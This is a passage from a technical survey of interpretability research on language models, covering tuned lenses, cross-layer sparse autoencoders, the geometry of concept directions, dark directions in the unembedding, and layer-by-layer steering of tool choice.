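A translator could predict the output from features that the model never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most affect the lens's predictions and removes them from the model.

1. Take a unit vector v and replace each hidden state's component along v with that component's average over the dataset.
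2. Measure how much the lens's output changes, as an average KL divergence. This is the influence of v on the lens.
3. Search for the v with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Remove each direction from the model's own hidden states in the same way, at all token positions, and let the remaining layers run. The change in the final output is the direction's influence on the model.

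They used the average rather than zero because a component might be large on every text yet carry no information about any of them. Setting it to zero would disrupt the model and make the component look important.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The reverse was somewhat more common, as even the directions with hardly any influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

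This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on spurious features, at least at that layer. The correlation may overstate the match, though, because some of the 0.89 could come just from how much hidden states vary along each direction. Removing a direction along which they vary widely changes them more than removing one along which they barely vary, and a larger change tends to have a larger effect on any function of the hidden state.

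The correlation also compares only the sizes of the effects. If removing a direction halves the lens's probability for "dog", the model's probability for "dog" should fall too. Belrose and colleagues call this stimulus-response alignment. To measure it, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the hidden state's components along them, one token at a time, with those from a randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's final log-probabilities. Alignment is the cosine between the two, weighted by the model's original probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for little.

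Alignment rose with depth, as expected, since fewer layers remain to alter the change. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

### The untested directions of named tokens

Neither experiment used the direction of a specific token. Causal basis extraction finds its directions by optimisation, and these need not correspond to any particular word, such as "dog".

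Stimulus-response alignment comes closer, but it still doesn't test steering. For a small change d, the lens's logits change by about W_U A_l d and the model's by about W_U J d. Alignment is high if these two vectors are similar for changes within the ten-dimensional space that the experiment varied. To steer towards "dog" with the tuned lens, one would add A_l^T w_dog, most of which may lie outside that space. Whether it raises "dog" depends on

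w_dog^T J A_l^T w_dog

and the experiment doesn't measure this quantity. It also swaps in values that the model produced on other texts, while steering can push a hidden state well outside its usual range.

In a small experiment, Belrose and colleagues used token readouts to edit models. MLPs write to the residual stream by adding vectors from a fixed set, in varying amounts. The researchers decoded these vectors into tokens, scored the tokens for toxicity, and switched off the most toxic vectors. In OPT-125M, the share of toxic outputs fell from 50% to 39% when they chose 20 vectors with the tuned lens, and to 43% with the logit lens. Four other small models showed no significant drop. The lens only selected which of the model's own vectors to remove, so this experiment also tests how well the lens decodes vectors.

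The intervention question stayed open for some time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes both lenses as primarily decoding tools whose use for interventions is "largely absent". *Verbalizable Representations*, however, tested the directions of named tokens. On questions with an intermediate concept, removing that concept's tuned-lens direction changed the output about half as much as removing its J-lens vector, and no more than removing its raw row.

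### One autoencoder for all layers

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for drift without relying on next-token predictions. They usually train one autoencoder per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 10. Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the hidden states from every layer, so that each feature has one direction for the whole network. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, since the residual stream carries vectors from earlier layers forward.

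For any one token, however, most features were active at only a single layer, which depended on the token. Over ten million tokens, the same feature was active at many layers, and more so in larger Pythia models. The layer at which a given feature was active varied only about 1–10% as much for a single token as it did across all tokens.

Drift could explain this, because if a concept's direction rotates between layers, the autoencoder will assign it to one feature at layer 5 and another at layer 10. Lawson and colleagues therefore passed the hidden states through pre-trained tuned-lens translators before the autoencoder, which should bring the layers into a common set of directions. For single tokens, activity spread over somewhat more layers, but across tokens it became less spread out, with a typical feature's variation in layer falling from 54–88% of the total to 37–41%.

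The effect on the autoencoder's accuracy was mixed too. When Lawson and colleagues replaced the model's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose as follows.

| Model | Rise in loss without translators | Rise in loss with translators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The translators may have been the wrong correction. They are trained only to predict the next token, which does little to make them realign directions that barely affect that prediction. Alternatively, the content itself may change between layers. Lawson and colleagues note that attention keeps bringing in new information, so early hidden states mostly encode the current token and later ones mostly encode its context. A feature would then switch off because the model no longer represents that concept at that layer,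 and no translator could restore it.

Single-layer features may also result from the way autoencoders are trained. Crosscoders are autoencoders that learn from all layers jointly but give each feature a separate direction at each layer, so in principle they can follow a concept whose direction changes between layers. *fmxcoders* found that in standard crosscoders, too, each feature effectively depends on only one or two layers. The paper treats this as a failure of crosscoders because it holds that many features in the underlying models span several layers. If so, single-layer features in an autoencoder are weak evidence of drift in the model.

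Some evidence suggests that directions are stable across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found most residual-stream features changed relatively little across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features between layers 5 and 6 and compared their automatically generated descriptions. Pairs with very similar directions had more similar descriptions (a score of 0.68) than pairs with dissimilar directions (0.16). Nearly all the stable pairs represented single tokens, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

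So some token-specific directions keep their meaning, at least from one layer to the next. But a feature that marks the current token as "Matt" could persist only because no layer has overwritten it, and it might not lie along the output row for "Matt".

### Three phases across depth

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to find where in the hidden state the prediction lies. At each layer they took the directions that the lens's translator alters most, typically 5–15% of all dimensions, and compared the space these directions span with the corresponding space at the next layer.

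The similarity between neighbouring layers rose at first, stayed high through most of the network, and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues therefore divide the network into three phases. The table shows how often each lens ranked the model's final token first.

| Phase | Average share of layers | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 20% | 20–35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
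| Late | 21% | higher still | 30–50% |

In most layers of these models, a linear map can recover the final token about a third to a half of the time, while the raw output rows almost never do. Deeper models mainly have a longer middle phase. The late phase, in which the raw rows become usable for reading, lasts roughly the same number of layers, so it makes up a smaller share of a deeper network.

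A 20% success rate after one layer doesn't require much computation, because the current token alone is often enough to guess the next one ("New" suggests "York"). Still, a constant bias couldn't achieve that rate, because no single token makes up a fifth of ordinary text. The matrix A_l thus seems to matter more in the early layers of these models than in those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The compared spaces show where the translator makes its largest corrections, not where any given word lies. Lombardo and colleagues made no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational.

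In the late phase, the layers' updates become up to ten times larger and concentrate on fewer directions as the prediction aligns with W_U. This agrees with the sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues saw at the last layer. It is also compatible with the Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed for Llama 3.1 8B, where late layers mostly stretched vectors rather than rotating them, because a layer can pass on a small change almost unrotated while adding a large new vector of its own. A raw row of W_U added at such a layer could reach the output with its direction nearly intact, even if the model had not yet written its own prediction along that row.

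## The last layer: why the direction that reads a concept is not the one that changes it

At the last layer, no computation remains that could rotate a token's direction, so drift can't explain why reading a concept and changing it would require different directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that they still do. Its theory concerns the last hidden state after normalisation, written z here, so the logit of token t is exactly w_t · z.

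### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect. For example, king/queen and actor/actress define male→female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

Each pair gives a measuring direction. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are (w_queen − w_king) · z, whatever the preceding text. If the row differences of all the pairs point the same way, that direction measures gender for all of them. Unlike the row difference, a classifier trained on hidden states could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness if most French texts in its training data were about men.

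An intervening direction is a difference d between the last hidden states of two texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The texts must differ in the odds of male and female but agree on every other separable concept. Adding d must therefore raise "queen" over "king" without raising "roi" over "king", so d must be at right angles to the measuring directions of those other concepts. The measuring direction for gender need not meet that condition.

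Suppose the output rows are king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (0.6, 0.8) and reine = (1.6, 0.8). The measuring directions are then (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language, and the cosine between them is 0.6.

| Step added to z | Length | "queen" over "king" | "roi" over "king" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the raw row difference | 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | +1 | 0 |

The raw difference is still the shortest step that raises "queen" over "king" by 1. But it also multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by 1.8, because the French rows lie partly along the female direction. Avoiding this side effect requires a step 25% longer.

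### The inverse covariance

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, finding the second step this way would require the measuring directions of 4,095 other concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch avoid this by assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept doesn't help predict the value of a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman.

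Under this assumption, and if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, each output row is the mean row plus a sum of concept directions g_k in uncorrelated amounts. With the g_k as the columns of a matrix G, the covariance of the rows is

Cov = G D G^T

where D is diagonal. It follows that Cov^-1 g_k is a multiple of the k-th column of (G^T)^-1, which is at right angles to every g_j except g_k. So Cov^-1 g_k is the intervening direction. In the example, multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance of the four rows gives (4, −3), which points the same way as (1, −0.75).

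The causal inner product of two directions u and v is u^T Cov^-1 v. It makes separable concepts orthogonal and converts measuring directions into intervening ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that some such conversion is unavoidable. If we change the coordinates of the hidden states with a matrix A, a difference d between two hidden states becomes A d, but a measuring direction g has to become (A^T)^-1 g to give the same readings. The paper proves that no rule for converting between the two kinds of direction holds under every such change of coordinates, unless we first choose an inner product. Adding a raw row amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product.

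### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and four pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because it splits into "prin" and "cess". They averaged the row differences over a concept's pairs to get its measuring direction.

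For 26 of the 27 concepts, the row difference of a held-out word pair aligned much better with the average of the other pairs' differences than differences between random words did. The exception was thing→part (bus, seats). Under the causal inner product, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well, although it made frequent→infrequent overlap with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture the structure, but the causal inner product still worked.

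In a test of whether directions can read a concept from the model, the French→Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male→female direction didn't.

The test of changing the concept used 15 prompts that "king" would complete, such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of the male→female direction Cov^-1 g. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. After "Long live the", the top five tokens at the highest strength were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" came first and "queen" second.

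The stable log-odds of "King" over "king" are weaker evidence than 15 prompts would suggest, because adding d at the last layer changes them by (w_King − w_king) · d whatever the prompt is. The 15 prompts therefore amount to one measurement, which is a causal inner product much like the ones in the orthogonality test. Park, Choe and Veitch also didn't add the raw row difference for comparison, so the experiment shows that the converted direction works but not how much the conversion helped.

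### Is the orthogonality meaningful?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality is trivial. They mainly criticize a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extended the approach to more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Golechha and colleagues found the same right angles for made-up categories of unrelated objects, and for a random unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness were also orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Whitening, the transformation behind the causal inner product, spreads the matrix's rows as evenly as possible over all directions. Even without whitening, two random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

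This criticism of the evidence seems right, but it doesn't affect the algebra. If two measuring directions overlap, adding one of them also changes the logits of the other concept's tokens. It is still uncertain whether the covariance of the vocabulary gives the right correction for this overlap.

The evidence on whitening is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained autoencoders on the output rows themselves and got no meaningful features unless it whitened the rows first. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used whitening to carry concept vectors from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same eigenvalues but random directions, beat the rotation in 51.0%. The real directions of the covariance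 therefore added nothing to this task, though the task didn't involve side effects on other tokens.

Acharya and colleagues also found that, in the four models they checked, row differences lie mostly in directions where the output rows vary a lot. Activation-derived directions from the last layer lie mostly where the rows vary little in all 17 models, and this tendency was stronger than for random directions in 13 of them. Acharya and colleagues suggest that models rotate concepts into directions where the rows vary less while processing text. But the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch predicts a gap like this at the last layer even without rotation. Multiplying a row difference by Cov^-1 shrinks it where the rows vary a lot and enlarges it where they vary little, and the result should match a difference of hidden states.

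The method is also limited to binary concepts that single-token pairs can express, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Golechha and colleagues give truthfulness and sycophancy as examples of concepts it can't define.

### Log-odds are not probabilities

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), by the same three authors and Todd Nief, revises the theory. Keeping the log-odds of "King" over "king" constant doesn't keep their probabilities constant, because the softmax also assigns probability to every other token. After "He is my", a step from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Adding a measuring direction can instead make "friend" more likely partway through the step.

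Park, Nief and colleagues therefore look for the step that shifts the concept by a set amount and otherwise changes the prediction least, as measured by KL divergence. For a small step the solution is

d ∝ Cov_p^-1 g

where Cov_p is the covariance of the output rows weighted by the model's current probabilities. The earlier version weighted all tokens equally. The best direction for changing a concept now depends on the text, even at the last layer. When the model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", Cov_p has almost no variance towards "mother" and has no usable inverse, so in practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

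They tested this method, dual steering, on Gemma-3-4B with concepts such as English→French. When both methods gave the target concept the same probability, dual steering changed the rest of the prediction less than adding the measuring vector directly. Direct addition often did well when the vector was a difference between mean hidden states, which fits the 2023 theory that such differences are already intervening directions. Even then, it could reorder the other tokens.

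### What the unembedding matrix barely reads

Some directions in the hidden state hardly affect any logit. A singular value decomposition of W_U gives a set of orthogonal directions, each with a singular value equal to the size of the change in the logits after a unit step along it. In GPT-2 small, the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, drop to nearly zero at around the 755th of 768 directions (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). In LLaMA-2, Cancedda (2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*) found a decline only at the very end of the list and called the last 5% of directions dark.

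The singular value of a direction v is also the combined length of all the output rows' components along v. If it is close to zero, every token's output row has only a tiny component along v. Reading the hidden state with output rows therefore misses its component along v, and adding an output row to the hidden state leaves that component almost unchanged.

Converting a direction with Cov^-1 enlarges its components along directions in which the rows of W_U vary little. If one direction has a tenth of another's singular value, the rows have about a hundredth of the variance along the first, so Cov^-1 enlarges components along the first a hundredfold relative to the second. Much of an intervening direction's length can therefore lie along directions that have little effect on the logits. This is harmless after the final normalisation, but at an earlier layer it might affect the remaining layers'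 computations.

Models do use this space. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. These neurons lengthen the hidden state, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and every logit shrinks. If a hidden state of length 10 gains a component of length 10 at right angles, all logits fall to about 71% of their former size. A token that was 20 times as likely as another is then only about 8 times as likely.

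To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. The effect on the model's loss was about the same both times for 100 random neurons, but fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of it, and sometimes most of it, for six entropy neurons. The first-order formula w_t^T J d also holds the divisor fixed, so it would miss these neurons' main effect. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports autoencoder features in the same space, only some of which regulate confidence.

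Cancedda concluded from experiments that the dark directions mainly serve to make the first token a harmless target for spare attention. Cancedda had originally guessed that models use them to keep track of long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. In LLaMA-2 13B, an early MLP writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, and attention heads with nothing useful to copy attend to it. Removing dark components from this one token sharply raised the loss. Swapping dark components between different texts caused no such jump, because the first token is the same in every text and so the swap leaves it unchanged.

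Newer experiments make the original guess plausible again. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) exchanged the dark components of tokens other than the first, in four consecutive layers at a time. On random token sequences whose second half repeats the first, this cut Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy by up to 95%. They then gave models passages that contradict well-known facts and shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text at layers 20–23. The table shows how often the model favoured the right answer, which for the passages is the answer in the text. As a control, they shuffled components along directions from the middle of the list of singular values, choosing the number of directions to do equal damage on ordinary text.

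| Model | Task | Unchanged | Dark shuffled | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer from the passage | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | City facts from memory | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer from the passage | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | City facts from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, information that the model needs in order to use its context passes through directions that barely overlap with the output rows. This effect also appears in Llama but is much smaller. Cancedda may have missed this effect by measuring average loss on ordinary text, which Kuleshova and colleagues also found mostly unaffected.

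### Taking the theory to earlier layers

Park, Choe and Veitch don't address intermediate layers. Yao and colleagues point out that two layers of the same width need not share directions, so moving a direction between them requires an explicit map. For small steps, the Jacobian J provides one, but it maps measuring directions and steps differently. A measuring direction g at the last layer becomes J^T g at layer l, by the derivation given earlier for output rows, while a step d at layer l becomes J d at the last layer. If J is invertible, producing the step Cov_p^-1 g at the last layer requires the step J^-1 Cov_p^-1 g at layer l.

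Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the same direction in the form

d ∝ G_l^-1 J^T g, with G_l = J^T Cov_p J

Here G_l is the covariance of the output rows after J^T has carried them back to layer l. Carrying a row back corrects for what the later layers do to a small step, but the rows for different tokens still overlap, and G_l^-1 is needed to remove that overlap. A carried-back row can also capture information that the raw row misses. If later layers turn information in the near-null space into a prediction, J^T w_t has a component there even though w_t has almost none.

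Wang and colleagues tested the correction on three verb inflections (such as run→runs), using a mean-difference probe at the last layer as g. They adjusted each method's strength to reach the same probability of the target form, then measured the KL divergence among all other tokens. This divergence was larger when they added J^T g without the correction, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. When they added a difference of mean activations instead, the factors were 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.

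The correction takes a lot of computation because J and Cov_p depend on the text. Even an approximation took up to a few hundred partial runs of the 8-billion-parameter models per case. The correction also accounts only for the effect on the next token, whereas attention can carry a change at an intermediate layer to every later position.

Its aim may not suit intermediate layers either. At the last layer, a clean edit changes only the concept's own words. But replacing "spider" with "ant" halfway through the network should change the answer from "8" to "6", and a method that minimises changes to unrelated tokens would penalise that change.

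## Tool choice: steering with output rows and with activation differences, layer by layer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied tool calling, in which a model writes the name of a program, such as a weather service, for other software to run. They compared steering with raw output rows and steering with differences of mean activations at a series of depths. The method that worked better at the last layer worked worse in the middle of the network, which would not happen if the later layers left directions unchanged.

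### Fifteen tools and four directions

The prompt lists 15 tools with names like "translate", "play_music" and "get_weather", gives a user's request, and begins the model's answer, ending with the quotation mark that opens the tool's name, so the model's next token is the start of the name. For each tool, Wu and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two requests that call for it, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?". The direction from tool a to tool b is the mean for b minus the mean for a. They added this direction once, at the last prompt token, and counted a success if the model then wrote b's full name.

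Steering this way works well at the last layer. On requests not used to build the directions, it switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. The eight models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

To compare output rows with activation differences, Wu and colleagues steered 100 of the pairs at seven layers in each of three models. They tested four directions: the mean difference, the output row for the first token of the target's name, that row minus the source tool's row, and a random direction. They made each step as long as the distance between the two tools' means at that layer. They multiplied each output row by the final normalisation's gain, which turns the row by about 36 degrees in Gemma-3-4B.

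The table gives the percentage of pairs switched.

| Model | Layer | Mean difference | Difference of rows | Target's row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 41 | 20 | 10 |
| | 27 | 45 | 70 | 54 |
| | 30 | 49 | 71 | 66 |
| | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| | 33 (last) | 44 | 71 | 66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | 28 | 59 | 36 | 10 |
| | 32 | 66 | 78 | 54 |
| | 34 | 66 | 75 | 39 |
| | 35 (last) | 67 | 78 | 73 |
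| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| | 20 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| | 25 | 44 | 73 | 50 |
| | 28 | 55 | 73 | 58 |
| | 30 | 62 | 73 | 53 |
| | 31 (last) | 53 | 73 | 68 |

The random direction never switched a call. At the layers missing from the table (8 and 17 in Gemma, 9 and 18 in Qwen, 8 in Llama), no direction switched more than 1% of pairs.

The mean difference steers better at the earliest layers where steering works, but the difference of rows steers better at later layers. The crossover falls between layers 22 and 27 in Gemma, 28 and 32 in Qwen, and 20 and 25 in Llama, about 65–90% of the way through the network. The target's row alone does worse than the difference of rows at nearly every layer where either works. In Qwen, the target's row alone beats the mean difference only at the last layer.

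Wu and colleagues say this run mixed protocols. They repeated it more strictly, with all 210 pairs, held-out requests, steps 0.7 times as long, and tools renamed so that no two names shared a first token. The mean difference again switched more pairs than the difference of rows at an intermediate layer of each model, with 108 against 37 at layer 20 of Gemma, 123 against 69 at layer 24 of Qwen, and 63 against 9 at layer 16 of Llama. At the last layer, the difference of rows switched all 210 pairs in every model, while the mean difference switched 165–188. The researchers picked the intermediate layers with the largest gap after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gap. But when they held out different requests and kept the same layers, the mean difference still beat the target's row every time.

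### Why nothing works early

The failure of every direction in the early layers is weak evidence of drift, because the last prompt token doesn't yet contain information about which tool to choose there. Wu and colleagues took two requests for different tools and replaced the first one's hidden state at that token with the second's. In Gemma, this closed none of the gap between the two tools' logits at layer 13 and 76% of it at layer 20. In Qwen, it closed 2% at layer 18 and 69% at layer 23. Attention seems to bring this information to the last prompt token at about this depth. Replacing only the attention output at that token closed 44% of the gap at layer 23 of Gemma and 41% at layer 24 of Qwen.

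Adding an output row at an earlier layer could still have worked through the skip path, because the researchers added the row at the same position where the model predicts the first token of the tool's name. But the step-size rule probably puts the rows at a disadvantage, since it makes the steps in early layers short if the tools' mean activations are close together there.

A different rule for step size might therefore move the crossover. But step size doesn't explain why the mean difference led 46 to 0 at layer 23 of Qwen, where both directions had the same length. Something in the remaining twelve layers responds to the mean difference but not to the output rows.

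### What the algebra settles at the last layer

At the last layer, output rows steer better than activation differences because, as the algebra given earlier shows, the difference of two rows, w_b − w_a, widens the gap between the two logits more than any other step of the same length. In the strict run, the mean activation difference had a cosine of 0.13–0.25 with w_b − w_a at that layer, so a step of equal length along it moved the gap only 13–25% as much. The mean difference still switched most tool calls because the steps were long.

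Wu and colleagues also removed the component along w_b − w_a from the mean difference and stretched the remainder to the original length. At the last layer, this direction switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs. This also follows from the algebra, because a step at right angles to w_b − w_a can only rescale the gap. If the model was going to name a, b still scores below a after the step.

The same test is informative in the middle of the network because no formula determines the result there. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched in the test with the renamed tools.

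| Model | Layer | Mean difference | Without the component along the rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20 | 108 | 101 |
| | 23 | 170 | 101 |
| | 26 | 184 | 46 |
| | 30 | 192 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 123 | 103 |
| | 28 | 183 | 147 |
| | 32 | 189 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 63 | 60 |
| | 22 | 160 | 130 |
| | 28 | 169 | 32 |

Where steering with the mean difference most outperforms steering with the output rows, its effect hardly depends on its component along those rows. Within about ten more layers, the effect depends almost entirely on that component. The cosine between the two directions changes much less, from 0.05 at layer 20 of Gemma to 0.20 at layer 26. A component too small to notice when comparing the directions can therefore account for nearly all of the steering effect or almost none of it, depending on the layer.

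### A few percent of the direction

Mean differences at the last layer align with the output rows more than random directions do. Averaged over 198 pairs, their cosine with the difference between rows was 0.12–0.24 in instruction-tuned models and 0.07–0.12 in base models, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. The component along the target's row alone has 7–17% of the mean difference's length, or about 0.5–3% of its squared length.

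Wu and colleagues steered 30 pairs at the last layer, using each of the two parts separately. This time they removed only the target's row, so what remained could still contain the source's row. The numbers are percentages of pairs switched.

| Direction added | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole mean difference | 97 | 93 | 77 |
| Component along the target's row | 0 | 0 | 7 |
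| The same, stretched to full length | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Remainder | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The second line looks odd at first because the remainder is at right angles to the target's row. Before normalisation, it therefore adds nothing to the target's logit, and the small component raises that logit exactly as much as the whole direction does. The remainder must help by changing other logits, most likely by lowering the source tool's. Neither part is enough alone, because the source tool starts so far ahead. In another test, adding 20 to the logit of the target's first token, which multiplies its odds by almost 500 million, switched the call in only 23% of pairs in Gemma and 67% in Qwen and Llama.

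Removing the output rows of all 15 tools from the mean difference is a cleaner test because it also removes the source tool's row. At the last layer, the remainder switched at most 2 of 210 pairs. At the middle layers where the mean difference most outperformed the rows, the remainder kept 92–100% of the original switches.

### Names that start alike

Four tools in the original list have names that begin with the token "get": "get_weather", "get_news", "get_stock_price" and "get_directions". The difference between any two of their first-token rows is zero, so seven of the 100 pairs in the first comparison had no row-difference direction to test.

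Shared first tokens also limit steering with mean differences at the last layer. A change there affects only the next token, because no later layer can carry it to other positions. Steering a weather request towards "get_news" can at best produce the token "get", which the model was going to write anyway. The model then continues from the unedited prompt and finishes with "get_weather".

This puts a ceiling on the original benchmark. Eleven tools have a first token of their own, and each can be the target from 14 sources, which makes 154 pairs. Each of those eleven tools, as a source, can also reach at most one of the "get" tools, since every attempt produces "get" and then the same continuation. The total is 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163, so their success rates of about 78% were close to the maximum. The ceiling also explains why the output rows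 levelled off at 71–78% in the first comparison and reached 100% once the tools had new names. (Renaming isn't an option for most concepts that take several tokens, which need other methods.)

The problem is worse with real programming interfaces. Wu and colleagues took three interfaces from each of five domains in the ToolBench collection. Interfaces in the same domain share a first token, such as "finance". Steering between domains moved the call to the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs, but to the right interface in only 8 to 12. A direction built from domain averages had exactly the same successes and failures. Steering between two interfaces in the same domain never worked.

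Two more controls suggest that the last-layer direction mainly reflects the tool's name. With readable names and short descriptions, steering switched 187 to 209 of 210 pairs in seven models. When the researchers replaced the names with "tool_00", "tool_01" and so on, it switched at most 2. When they shuffled the readable names among the tools' functions, in five of the seven models the direction followed the printed name rather than the name that would normally fit the function.

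### What the remainder does in the middle

Wu and colleagues conclude that the mean difference does more than raise the score of the target's name, and that part of it acts before the last layer. The second claim is well supported, but the first depends on what counts as raising a score. The most effective direction at layer 20 for raising the logit of b over a is J^T (w_b − w_a), the difference of output rows carried back to that layer. This may be almost at right angles to the raw difference, so removing the raw rows at layer 20 would leave most of it in place. The experiments show that middle-layer steering doesn't depend on raw output rows travelling along the skip path, but it could still work by raising the name's score through the later layers. Carried-back rows would be the right control, and a later study of concept vectors uses them.

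After steering from "translate" to "play_music", Gemma turned the request "Translate hello to French" into a call with "hello" as the song. Putting the target tool's name in the prompt, without steering, produced similar adjustments. The model can adjust the arguments based on the tool name it has just written, so these adjustments don't show that it had adopted the new tool as a plan.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the model's own variation the mean difference captures. They split the difference between two requests' hidden states into a part along the steering direction and a remainder, then added each part separately to the first request's hidden state. Across 29 layers in five models, the part along the steering direction had 30–84% of the effect of the whole difference, and the remainder had 17–49%. The mean difference is one important direction for tool choice among several.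 This test is less artificial than most steering because it adds only differences that the model produced.

Output rows were also poor for *reading* the tool in the middle layers. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, the researchers predicted the tool whose mean was closest to the hidden state, and compared this method with the logit lens. Random guessing would be right about 29% of the time.

| Layer | Nearest tool mean | Logit lens |
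| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 51% | 29% |
| 23 | 59% | 30% |
| 28 | 61% | 28% |
| 35 (last) | 62% | 62% |

The logit lens was no better than chance at layer 28 but matched the tool means by the last layer. However, the tool means may reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's choice of tool. A small text encoder given only the request, with no list of tools, identified the correct tool 81% of the time.

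### Do activation-derived directions drift too?

Wu and colleagues computed new mean differences at every layer, so their results don't show whether a direction measured at layer 20 would still be right at layer 30. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* provides evidence on this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each in a separate run, to improve the model's mathematics when added at that layer. They then added a vector at one layer and compared the change it caused at a later layer with the vector trained for that later layer.

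The similarity fell quickly. The change caused by the vector from layer 14 had a cosine of 0.53 with layer 15's own vector, 0.23 with layer 17's and 0.11 with layer 20's. For vectors from the first few layers, the cosine was mostly below 0.1 in the second half of the network. The changes were not random noise, however, because at any given layer an early vector pushed the hidden states of different tokens in roughly similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.3 or more to the average change.

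Separately trained vectors may have low similarity because the layers between them turned the direction, or because training found a different way to improve the model at each layer. The researchers favour the second explanation. They trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither performed as well as the original at its layer. This rules out the idea that any direction would do at those layers, but it doesn't show that layers 14 and 20 work differently.

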